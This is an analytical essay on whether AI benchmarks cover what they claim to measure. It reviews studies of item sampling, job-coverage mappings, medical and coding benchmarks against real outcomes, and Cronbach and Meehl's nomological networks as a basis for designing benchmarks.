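The review by Bean and colleagues has the broadest evidence on how designers choose their items. They began with 46,114 papers from three machine-learning conferences (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, 2018 to 2024) and three language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2020 to 2024). A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and a language model cut these to 522. In a check on 50 papers, the model rejected one of the nine that human reviewers would have kept. Then 29 experts read the 522 and kept 445.

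One expert coded each paper, and a second expert coded a random 46 of them. Their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it varied widely between questions.

Bean and colleagues distinguished four ways of choosing items, and many benchmarks combined several:

| Sampling method | How designers choose items | Used at all | Used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
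| Convenience | Take a dataset because it is readily accessible | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Targeted | Define the space of tasks and deliberately pick items within it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | Keep the items in a larger set that meet stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random | Define the space of tasks and draw items at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The 39.3% is the sum of the review's figures for benchmarks that used only convenience sampling (12.3%) and those that combined it with other methods (27.0%). In their recommendations, Bean and colleagues quote the 27.0% as if it were the total, which leaves out the 12.3%. These figures are all rough, because sampling was among the questions the experts agreed on least. When two of them coded the same paper, their answers overlapped by only 37.8% on average, and their agreement score was 0.122.

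The other methods can also depend on what is available. SWE-bench used explicit rules, which fits the definition of criterion sampling, but it applied them to a set of public pull requests. Another benchmark in the review used a random sample of informal passages from Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. Even if the sample represents the database well, it can't represent writing that doesn't appear in academic papers.

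The experts agreed more about where items came from, with a score of 0.561. Designers reused items from existing benchmarks in 42.6% of benchmarks and used human exams or other existing sources in 38.2%. They wrote new items by hand in 43.3% and generated items with language models in 31.2%. These figures overlap because only a third of the benchmarks had a single source. When designers reuse items, a facet missing from the old benchmark will also be missing from the new one unless someone adds it.

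Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query that answers someone's question. 28.5% used only artificial tasks, such as reading an invented conversation and saying what each participant believes. Most benchmarks also used exact matching, which favours work with a definite answer. Only 13.0% used human ratings and 17.1% used a language model as a judge, which are the usual ways to score work with no single correct answer, such as an essay or a piece of advice.

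Few designers checked what their benchmarks might have missed by relying on available data. Detailed counts from Bean and colleagues show that only 23 articles compared their results with a more realistic setting. They report the share as 31.2%, but most of the articles in that figure had benchmarks that the experts already considered realistic.

A missing facet matters most when designers claim to measure a whole phenomenon. In the review, experts judged that 196 benchmarks claimed to cover everything in their definition, and 253 only a subset. In 61.2% of benchmarks the phenomenon had several parts, so a designer could easily test some and miss others. The review reports that 78.2% of articles defined the phenomenon they were measuring, although two experts who coded the same paper agreed about this only 53.7% of the time. The appendix lists 225 definitions as contested and 203 as widely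 agreed.

Open exaggeration seems to be rare in these papers. The experts judged that the claims matched the scope of the definition in 435 cases and exceeded it in only 18, and they agreed closely with one another. But they compared the claims with the definitions, not with the test items. A designer could define reasoning broadly, make equally broad claims about it and still test only the parts for which data were available.

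The review leaves out benchmarks released after 2024 and those that companies release without peer review. Benchmarks such as *MMDM* suggest that designers still select data in similar ways, but there is no comparable count for the past two years.

### Questions that current models fail

Choosing questions that models get wrong keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but makes its content depend on the weaknesses of particular models. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* from nearly 1,000 experts and offered $500,000 in prizes. They banned open-ended questions and required short, easily verified answers. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, and questions the models could answer went no further. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers. The public exam contains 2,500 questions.

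GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam. Phan and colleagues say that such low scores are partly by design. The selection had removed most of the questions GPT-4o could answer, so its score doesn't show that it could answer only 2.7% of the questions an expert might ask. Nobody can work out the true figure from the number of attempts, because some attempts may have been revised versions of the same question. The exam can still help to compare later models, but a score on it doesn't estimate how much academic knowledge a model has.

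The selection also affects what kinds of question remain. Requiring short, certain answers that the best models get wrong favors difficult mathematics and very obscure facts. One sample question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Planning an experiment may be just as hard for a model, but it has no short answer that a program could check. Questions with wrong answer keys also get through easily, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. This probably helps explain why Zhai and colleagues had to correct so many of the exam's questions.

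Phan and colleagues wrote that even a high score on the exam would not by itself suggest that a model can do research autonomously. By August 2026 the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 55.5%. Models have therefore made a lot of progress on questions that their predecessors failed, but the exam still contains no open-ended research.

### Borrowing exams made for people

Publishers of professional exams decide in advance which topics to cover and in what proportions, so a benchmark made from exam questions might also cover the subject well. Under the professional standards for human tests that Jiang and colleagues describe, publishers also review each question and try it out on a representative sample of people before using it. Questions developed this way probably support claims about knowledge of a subject better than questions collected without a plan.

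But designers who borrow the questions may not preserve the plan. Students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). The questions cover 57 subjects and include practice material for the Graduate Record Examination, which many American graduate schools use for admissions, and for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Free practice questions may not cover topics in the same proportions as the exam. The researchers also grouped subjects partly by availability, putting those without thousands of free questions into a category called "Other", along with subjects that didn't fit elsewhere.

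The MMLU researchers made every question multiple-choice because generated text is hard to score. Yet they wrote that legal understanding includes the ability to "provide answers with stipulations and explanations". American bar exams generally test this ability with essays, which a multiple-choice benchmark can't include. Phan and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best models scored over 90% on MMLU. A successor, MMLU-Pro, has harder questions and more wrong answers, but a model still only has to pick the right option.

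Even a complete exam would have been designed to support a claim about people. A medical licensing exam, for example, helps show that someone is ready to practise as a doctor. Its written questions don't need to cover everything a doctor does, because the candidates have also spent years in medical school, where teachers watched them examine patients. A model with the same score has had no such training. Exam publishers also have little reason to test what nearly every candidate can do. Bean and colleagues note that an exam is unlikely to ask the same question in several wordings, although a small change in wording can affect a language model's answer.

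Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, which keeps its arithmetic simple because contestants can't use calculators. This makes sense for people, since someone who had found the right method could otherwise lose marks on a long multiplication, but it leaves harder calculations untested when the problems are used for models. If the last step of a problem is to multiply 12 by 15, a correct answer is little evidence that a model could use the same method when the last step is 48,271 times 90,536, and Bean and colleagues say that language models struggle with larger numbers. A benchmark designer could test this by changing the numbers in the problems, but adding more past AIME papers would not help, because their arithmetic is simple too.

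## What studies have found missing from benchmarks

Knowing how designers choose items helps us guess what a benchmark leaves out, and researchers have checked for these omissions in two ways. In a coverage study, they match benchmark items to an existing description of the domain and count the empty categories. In a criterion study, they check whether models with high scores also succeed at what people take the scores to represent, such as diagnosing patients. A coverage study can identify a missing part but can't show that its absence makes the scores misleading. Researchers can show that with a criterion study, but often can't tell from it why the scores mislead people.

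### Matching benchmark tasks to jobs

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 benchmarks for AI agents working in settings such as a web browser with O*NET, a US government database that describes the work people do in each occupation. The study uses two sets of O*NET categories. One sorts 1,016 occupations into 23 job families, such as management or legal work. The other lists 41 activities that occur across many jobs, such as getting information or resolving conflicts.

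The researchers gave GPT-5 the instructions for each task and asked it to name every O*NET category the task involved. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, many of them nearly alike. For the larger benchmarks, the researchers therefore drew tasks in small batches until new batches added few new categories, which left 10,288 tasks to classify. Coverage is the share of categories that at least one task falls into. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

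| Benchmark | Tasks | Job families covered | Activities covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 11 of 23 | 24 of 41 |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 3 of 23 | 7 of 41 |
| WebShop | 12,251 | 2 of 23 | 5 of 41 |
| WorkArena | 16,833 | 6 of 23 | 9 of 41 |
| All 43 benchmarks | 72,342 | 13 of 23 (56.5%) | 35 of 41 (85.4%) |

GDPval, in which models produce documents and spreadsheets for 44 occupations, is the smallest benchmark in this table and has by far the widest coverage. WebShop has over 50 times as many tasks, but they all involve shopping on a website.

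A category counts as covered if it contains a single task, so Wang and colleagues also looked at how the tasks are distributed. Most of the effort goes into computing and mathematics, which they put at 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the mapped examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and legal work for 0.3%. They estimate that 88% of management work and about 70% of the work in the other two fields is digital, so physical work does not explain their small shares. They suggest that benchmark designers prefer work with clear instructions and results that are easy to verify.

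The tasks cluster in two activities, getting information and working with computers, and few involve interacting with other people. The researchers emphasise that these two activities together represent less than 5% of employment, weighted by how important each activity is in each job, though the separate figures they give, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%. If employment were spread evenly over O*NET's 41 activities, any two would have 4.9%, so the small share mostly reflects how finely O*NET divides up work, rather than a severe mismatch.

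The missing fields may also be less neglected than they look. Wang and colleagues included only agent benchmarks, and they note that ordinary benchmarks already test many of the simpler steps in these fields.

### Two counts that disagree

Blair Hudson of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia matched 452 benchmarks to O*NET's 41 work activities to help banks choose between models using published scores (*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The benchmarks covered only 24 of the activities. The other 17 are physical or managerial, such as operating vehicles, coaching, staffing and negotiating. More than 300 benchmarks fall under processing information, and more than 300 under making decisions and solving problems.

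Hudson studied ten times as many benchmarks as Wang and colleagues but found that they covered 11 fewer activities. In Wang and colleagues' earlier study, GDPval alone covered 24 activities, as many as all 452 benchmarks covered in Hudson's, even though Hudson's catalogue includes versions of GDPval.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. Wang and colleagues included two benchmarks of physical work and two of social interaction, while Hudson used a catalogue of scores that developers and testers had reported for language models. An activity with no benchmark in that catalogue may have one elsewhere. But judging by the GDPval figures, the method of matching also seems to matter a great deal. GPT-5 labelled individual tasks with everything they involved, whereas Hudson assigned whole benchmarks by hand. If one task in GDPval involves some negotiation, negotiation counts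 as covered under the first method but probably not under the second.

Both methods need a rule for how much of an activity a benchmark must involve to count as covering it. Hudson's table lists 21 benchmarks under "Assisting and Caring for Others". One is HealthBench, which tests how models respond to people's health questions. The list also includes a set of translation tasks, MMLU, and WMDP, which tests for knowledge that could help someone make weapons. A model could get full marks on these three without assisting or caring for anyone. Hudson calls the matching a candidate that others should check, not validated ground truth.

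People who checked GPT-5's labels for Wang and colleagues agreed with about nine in ten. This suggests the labels are reliable in obvious cases, but many tasks have no single correct label. One task, building a music recommendation system, could be classified as media because of its subject or as computing because of the work involved.

### Work that the tests do not check

A benchmark task can require an activity that its score doesn't measure. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that designers publish a one-page record of the activity the benchmark represents, the setting in which it tests that activity, what the work should produce, and the part of that output the score measures. For the first entry, the paper offers 18 activities, such as analysis, record-keeping and advising, derived from thousands of O*NET task descriptions.

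The researchers' main example comes from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. One task asks for a program that uploads a file of users to a storage service. Six tests check that the program runs and leaves a correctly formatted file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded file with the original. They wrote one program that uploaded five invented users, another that uploaded only the first row, and a third that scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. Adding one line to the tests caught all three.

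The researchers then read the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type. For 13 tasks, a program could change information it was supposed to preserve and still pass. They confirmed this by running programs for two tasks and judged the rest from the code. Two researchers independently classified the tasks and agreed on 21 of the 25. Most of the affected tasks involved whole collections of records, which are harder to check than a single value.

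A coverage study based only on the task instructions would count APEX-SWE as covering record-keeping. But the scores on these 13 tasks don't measure whether the records are right, so published coverage figures may overstate how much the scores measure.

Hua and colleagues count an unchecked requirement as a flaw, which they call an evaluation gap, only if the task or the benchmark's own claim includes it. For example, OfficeQA Pro claims to measure reasoning grounded in a set of government documents, but it scores only the final number, which a model might have remembered from training. If the requirement comes only from wider professional practice, they call it a scope boundary. One GDPval task asks for a tool to assess the risk of giving someone a federal grant. In a real office, someone would also have to approve and archive the tool, but GDPval never claimed to test that. The score remains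 valid for what GDPval does claim, though not for a claim that the model could manage grants.

The same distinction applies to the O*NET counts. The gaps they show matter when someone uses a collection of agent benchmarks to argue that AI can do most human work. Leaving out legal work is not a flaw in SWE-bench itself, because its designers never claimed to test it.

### Counting the parts of a psychological construct

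If someone has already listed the facets of a construct, researchers can count how many a test covers. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, describe an example from human testing. In 1982, Moran compared the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire about the severity of depression, with the nine criteria for depression in the standard psychiatric manual. The questionnaire covered six criteria well, covered changes in sleep and eating only partly, and left out agitation.

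In 2020, Beaudoin and colleagues used studies of children to derive a list of theory-of-mind abilities called ATOMS (Abilities in Theory of Mind Space). It covers seven kinds of mental state: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts (what someone sees or hears) and non-literal communication, such as sarcasm. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (2023) sorts language-model benchmarks by these states, and *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) does the same for newer benchmarks, including some that use images or video.

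Psychologists have studied beliefs more than the other six states, usually with false-belief tests. In the best known, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child must say where Sally will look for it. The questions in a benchmark of such stories are only about beliefs, but a model must also keep track of what Sally saw to answer correctly. The benchmark covers at least two of the seven states if we count everything an item requires, as GPT-5 did with the work tasks.

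The boundaries between categories can also change the number of gaps found. The 2025 survey classes questions about a person's goals, which appear in two of the benchmarks, under intentions. But ATOMS defines a desire as what someone wants or hopes to achieve, which fits a goal at least as well. Moving those questions to desires would fill a gap there and might open one under intentions, even though the benchmarks would be the same. And because the ATOMS list comes from existing studies of children, it can't show that a benchmark omits something psychologists had not yet tested.

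### Exam questions and hospital records

MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, most of which describe a patient in a short paragraph. People often take a high score as evidence that a model has medical knowledge. Alaa and colleagues tested whether that knowledge carries over to real patients. For each question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they searched a large hospital's records for ten cases in which a doctor had entered the same drug or diagnosis in the patient's plan. They asked the models to make the same decisions from the doctors' notes.

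All seven models did worse on the real cases than on the exam. The first three columns of figures come from the study, and the last can be worked out from them:

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Cases matched to questions it got right | Cases matched to questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
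| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

The last column can be calculated from the others because a model's accuracy on all the real cases is a weighted average of the last two columns. For PMY MedLlama, 0.36 = 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × x, so x is 0.09. The calculated figures are approximate, and the calculation is valid only if the MedQA scores are for the same questions that the researchers matched to cases.

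Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct answer on MedQA does not strongly predict success on similar real cases, because a model's accuracy on cases matching the questions it got right is only a little higher than its overall accuracy. But overall accuracy already includes those cases. Comparing the last two columns suggests a stronger link, since five of the seven models do much better on real cases when they answered the matching question correctly.

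MedQA is much worse at showing which model is best. The rank correlation between the first two columns is about zero, and Llama 3, second to last on the exam, did best on the real cases. Seven models are too few to measure a correlation well, and GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real cases, which lowered its score. Still, MedQA seems more useful for predicting which topics a particular model will handle well than for choosing a model for a hospital.

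The researchers also sorted MedQA questions and hospital notes into 15 kinds of clinical situation and found that MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. Using a standard medical vocabulary, they counted far more concepts in the hospital notes than in the exam's descriptions. Exam writers include only what a candidate needs, so they leave out the irrelevant detail common in real notes.

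The drop in accuracy could reflect a facet missing from the exam, the ability to find what matters in a messy record, but there are other possible explanations. The exam may be easier because it lists possible answers, which the hospital notes don't. The models' MedQA scores fell as the researchers added more options. Some models may also have seen the exam questions in training. The matching may be poor, because two patients can need the same drug for different reasons. A model that suggests a different drug from the doctor's would also count as wrong, even if the drug were equally suitable. The experiment changed too many things at once to separate these causes.

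### Medical advice with a person in the middle

A later experiment isolated one difference between a test and real use. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on what each patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

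The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. When given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but participants using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did significantly better, with odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times those of participants using the models. The models alone were right about what the patient should do 56.3% of the time, while participants using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

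Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and in nine of those the participant never supplied the missing symptoms. Even when a model did mention a relevant condition, participants often failed to include it in their answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and participants were poor at identifying the correct ones.

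Bean, Payne and colleagues also gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, but the models' scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Simulated patients, played by a language model, identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results did not show which scenarios real people would find difficult.

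This is better evidence of a missing facet than the hospital comparison, because the models and scenarios stayed the same and only a human user was added. Leaked exam questions can't explain the drop, since the doctors had written new scenarios and the models did well on them by themselves. The test doesn't measure whether a model can get the necessary facts from someone who doesn't know which symptoms matter, or give advice that the person will understand and follow. AIhub's *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026) similarly attributes the gap to unstated assumptions about the conversation and how people behave.

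However, the users were partly responsible for the failures, and they were imagining an illness they didn't have. The experiment took place in 2024, so its percentages may not hold for current models. MedQA may still be a reasonable test of medical knowledge, but it is a very incomplete test of the ability to advise the public.

Benchmarks can also underestimate how useful a system is. *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* points out that some health AI systems with modest benchmark results have clearly benefited patients, while others with high accuracy on past data have failed in practice.

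### Code that passes the tests but fails review

SWE-bench Verified checks whether a code change passes tests, but in a real open-source project a maintainer also has to accept the change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written changes for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The changes came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

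Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 changes written by people that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this correction, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The correction assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good change by a model as a good change by a person.

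The reasons for rejection reveal two different flaws in the benchmark. Some changes were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. The tests never measure code quality, which is a facet of programming, as SWE-bench's designers had noticed. Other changes broke something else in the program or didn't fix the reported problem. The tests were meant to catch such failures, so these rejections show that the benchmark includes this facet but measures it badly. More thorough tests could catch these failures but would do little to measure code quality.

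OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that tests can also reject good work, because programmers write them to check one particular change. METR found this for only one of 27 issues, but its sample was small and covered only three projects. A score on such a benchmark can therefore be too high for some reasons and too low for others, and the difference between the score and the acceptance rate shows only the net effect.

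METR's study shows that the score overstates how often a model's first attempt is ready to use. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after a review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems with style.

### Why every gap depends on a description

An empty category in a coverage study may not be a separate ability. O*NET's categories are designed to describe jobs, so two of them may require the same skill. Suppose models that are good at giving advice are nearly always good at coaching. A benchmark that tests advice and leaves out coaching would then rank models almost correctly, as the two-facet test did in the earlier illustration when the correlation between facets was 0.8. A single category might also include several largely unrelated abilities,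 and this could be true of "Making decisions and solving problems", which has more than 300 benchmarks.

Criterion studies compare scores with real outcomes, but they still need categories because someone has to choose the outcome. Using maintainers' decisions makes sense only if programming includes writing code that others can maintain, and using patients' decisions makes sense only if giving medical advice includes making oneself understood. A researcher who thought of programming as producing code that passes tests would conclude from METR's results that the reviewers were too strict, not that the benchmark had missed something.

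Each of these studies therefore needed an account of what the domain contains before it could find anything missing, and for jobs, depression and medical concepts, other people had already written one. Benchmark designers who want to measure reasoning have no government list of its parts, which is one reason Freiesleben wants them to begin with a theory. He also wants more than a list. O*NET lists 41 activities but includes no predictions about which ones should be equally easy for a capable model, so a designer can't use it to decide which of the 17 empty categories in Hudson's table are worth filling.

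## The nomological network, and how a benchmark would be built from one

Designers can use a list such as O*NET's to find what a benchmark leaves out, but not to judge how much each omission matters. For that, they need to know how the parts of an ability relate to one another and to other abilities. Cronbach and Meehl called a system of such relations a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. Freiesleben wants designers to write down a network for an ability such as reasoning and then build the benchmark from it.

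### Six principles

Cronbach and Meehl based the idea on six principles. In plain words:

1. To explain what something is, scientists state the laws in which it occurs. A nomological network is an interlocking system of such laws, which together make up a theory.
2. The laws can connect observations to each other, constructs to observations, or constructs to each other. They can hold without exception or only on average.
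3. A construct is acceptable only if at least some laws in its network involve things people can observe.
4. Learning more about a construct means adding to its network or making the laws in it more definite.
5. Scientists may add a construct or a relation if it leads to predictions that observations confirm, or if it lets them predict the same observations with fewer laws. When observations don't fit the network, they have some freedom in choosing what to change.
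6. Two very different procedures measure the same thing if the network ties both to the same construct. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a room, although they can't measure both in the same way.

Their example of test X, the possible measure of proneness to anxiety, involves all three kinds of law. One connects two observations. Students whose palms sweat more at the threat of failing psychology also tend to sweat more at the threat of failing mathematics (a correlation of 0.60). Other laws connect anxiety to observations, such as how tense a student seems to other people. These laws can also predict differences between groups, with average scores on X highest among patients with anxiety, lower among those with depression, and lowest among people with no diagnosis.

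The argument also relies on a law that Cronbach and Meehl leave unstated, connecting two constructs: proneness to anxiety has little to do with academic ambition. Without this law, finding that X's scores are unrelated to signs of ambition would not count in X's favour.

People can agree on whether a test is valid only if they accept roughly the same network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assaults on others and another who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. They could also disagree about construct underrepresentation, because a test that records only open assaults would be complete under the first definition and too narrow under the second.

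The network can be incomplete. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology works with "crude, half-explicit formulations" and that a new construct may have few known connections. But they wanted test developers to state the network clearly enough for others to accept or reject it.

### What a definition or a list lacks

A dictionary might define reasoning as drawing conclusions from information, which explains the word but doesn't predict what pattern of scores a good reasoner would get. Some apparent predictions also only restate definitions. If one questionnaire asks people whether they worry a lot and another asks whether they are often anxious, the answers will correlate because the questions mean nearly the same thing. *Measuring the menu, not the food* argues that some psychological findings are probably true only because of such overlaps in meaning, and that researchers have often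 failed to distinguish relations between meanings from relations between facts.

A list of facets, such as the seven mental states in ATOMS, names the parts of a construct but doesn't predict which of them should correlate. A test plan also sets the share of items on each topic, such as 30% syllogisms, but it doesn't predict whether someone who is good at syllogisms should also be good at anything else.

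A network also differs from a model of the mental process, which describes the steps between reading a question and answering it. A network can include laws about such steps, but many networks consist mostly of expected correlations between scores, and two people can get the same score by different methods. Cronbach and Meehl thought that watching people work was one of the best informal ways to find out what a test measures. A researcher named Lucas had used it to show that a US Navy aptitude test drew on two abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning.

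### Relations inside and outside a construct

In a nomological network for reasoning, internal relations connect reasoning to its facets, such as deduction and induction, and connect those facets to each other. External relations connect reasoning to other constructs, such as working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Designers need the internal relations to decide what to put in a benchmark, and can use the external ones only to check it afterwards.

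The inside relations should include whether the facets ought to correlate. If a test measures a general tendency to dominate other people, Cronbach and Meehl would expect people who choose the dominant answer to one item to choose it for others too. They warned that for other constructs, very similar answers across items may be a sign of lower validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up five signs that don't need to correlate. A low correlation between two facets is therefore a problem for some constructs and normal for others, and designers can't tell which from the scores.

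### A network for reasoning

The first of the four steps in Freiesleben's procedure is to define the network. For reasoning, he starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which many psychologists regard as the best-supported account of how human mental abilities relate to each other. The theory arranges these abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains many narrow abilities, and the middle level contains a smaller number of broad ones, including reasoning, working memory, processing speed and visual processing. The top level is a single general ability, g, which is meant to explain why people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others.

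The three psychologists CHC is named after never agreed on a single theory. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recalls that the test author Richard Woodcock arranged the joint label in 1999 for practical reasons, while teams were developing two intelligence tests. John Horn thought g was only a statistical abstraction. John Carroll thought it might reflect something biological, though he accepted that it could be a mathematical artefact. McGrew, who helped popularise the label, now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural. Designers who adopt CHC therefore still have to decide whether their network includes g. Freiesleben's procedure works either way, because it doesn't require a common factor to explain the relations between abilities.

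Freiesleben includes three kinds of task under reasoning: inductive tasks such as continuing a sequence, deductive tasks such as syllogisms, and planning tasks such as searching through several steps for a solution. *Intelligence across humans and machines* lists CHC's narrow reasoning abilities as induction, general sequential reasoning (roughly, working from premises to a conclusion) and quantitative reasoning. This list omits planning, so two teams that both start from CHC could build benchmarks with different facets.

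Freiesleben also calls the bottom level "tasks", although in CHC it consists of abilities. The difference matters because many tasks can test the same ability. Both sequences and analogies can test induction, for example. A benchmark that tests induction only with sequences may have a task for every ability in the network and still underrepresent induction.

Freiesleben's worked example relates reasoning to only two constructs outside it. He expects reasoning to have a positive link with working memory and no link with emotional intelligence, the ability to reason about emotions. He gives only the direction of each relation, not its size.

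He suggests that designers could find more relations by extracting them from how language models represent word meanings, or by learning them from data. But relations between word meanings may show only how people talk about abilities, which is the confusion that *Measuring the menu, not the food* describes. And if designers derive a relation from a set of benchmark scores, they can't use the same scores to confirm it.

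Freiesleben starts with a theory about people mainly because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense. He accepts that the network for language models may differ from the human one.

### A benchmark for each task

The second step is to build and validate a separate benchmark for each narrow task. For sequence continuation, one item might be 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, where each number is the sum of the previous two. An answer of 21 has an error of 0, any other answer has an error of 1, and the score is the average error across all items.

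Freiesleben recommends three checks, matching three of the kinds of validation that Cronbach and Meehl described. The first is content validity. The items should be a representative sample of the task, there should be enough of them, and the models should not have seen them in training. Machine-learning researchers know these statistical conditions well, but he adds that designers should also justify their choice of items and their definition of an error. Another item in his example is Monday, Wednesday, Friday. The next day is Sunday if the rule is to skip a day each time, but Monday if the sequence is a weekly class timetable. A designer who marks only one of these as correct should be able to explain why.

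The second check is concurrent validity. If two teams independently build good benchmarks of sequence continuation, models' scores on them should correlate strongly. The third, criterion validity, applies when people use a score to predict something outside the test. If a company picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score, someone should check whether models with higher scores fill in tax forms better.

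Designers could borrow items from established intelligence tests, but they would have to repeat these checks, because the publishers' evidence comes from human test-takers and a language model may have memorised the published items during training.

### Comparing the scores with the network

The third step is to combine the task scores into a reasoning score and check whether that score relates to other scores as expected. Freiesleben defines the reasoning score as a weighted average of the task scores, so the weights become part of the theory. A model that scores 90 on syllogisms and 50 on sequences gets a reasoning score of 70 if the two tasks count equally, but 60 if sequences count three times as much.

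Freiesleben then asks for two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is correlation with measures that should be related to the score, and discriminant evidence is low correlation with measures that should be distinct from it. He credits these checks to Cronbach and Meehl, whose anxiety example uses both, but the terms come from a 1959 paper by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) explains why a benchmark's scores should correlate with scores on benchmarks of the same skill, and less strongly with scores on benchmarks of other skills. If MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. But if MATH scores correlate just as strongly with scores on history trivia, there is little reason to think that the two math benchmarks measure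 anything specifically mathematical. They might measure a more general ability to do well on benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues looked for both kinds of evidence in the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what each one's designers said it measured, and set aside eight whose results were saturated or affected by formatting problems. Reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with each other, so the scores provided no evidence that reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities.

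BBQ, a test of social bias, seemed to measure something other than bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might say "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The average correlation between models' accuracy on BBQ and their scores on reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than the average correlation with other bias benchmarks.

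Two benchmarks can also correlate because they use the same format. Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring each construct by several methods, and using each method for several constructs. Scores for the same construct should then agree even when the methods differ, and should agree more than scores for different constructs. Desai and colleagues could not follow this design fully with existing benchmarks, but for a subset they compared the effects of a shared concept and a shared format, such as multiple choice. A shared format predicted how closely two benchmarks agreed about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Designers who test reasoning and working memory entirely by multiple choice may therefore find the positive correlation they expected even if the two abilities are unrelated.

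Discriminant evidence can sometimes show how much of the variation in test scores is irrelevant to the construct. In Cronbach and Meehl's hypothetical example, creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, but a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. At least 16% of the reliable variance in creativity scores (0.40 squared) must then be irrelevant to creativity. This calculation doesn't show whether the test covers all of creativity.

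### When a missing facet would show up

The simplest way to find a missing facet is to compare the benchmark with the facets inside the network. If the network includes syllogisms and the benchmark has none, the gap is visible before anyone tests a model. Outside relations can sometimes provide a second check.

To see which, we can extend the earlier illustration, again with invented numbers. Reasoning has five equally important facets, every pair of which correlates at 0.5, and a benchmark measures two of them perfectly. Each facet also has some correlation, w, with working memory. For a test that adds up m facets, we find the correlation between the test and working memory by adding up w for those facets and dividing by the standard deviation of the total:

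correlation with working memory = (sum of w over the tested facets) / √( m(1 + (m − 1) × 0.5) ).

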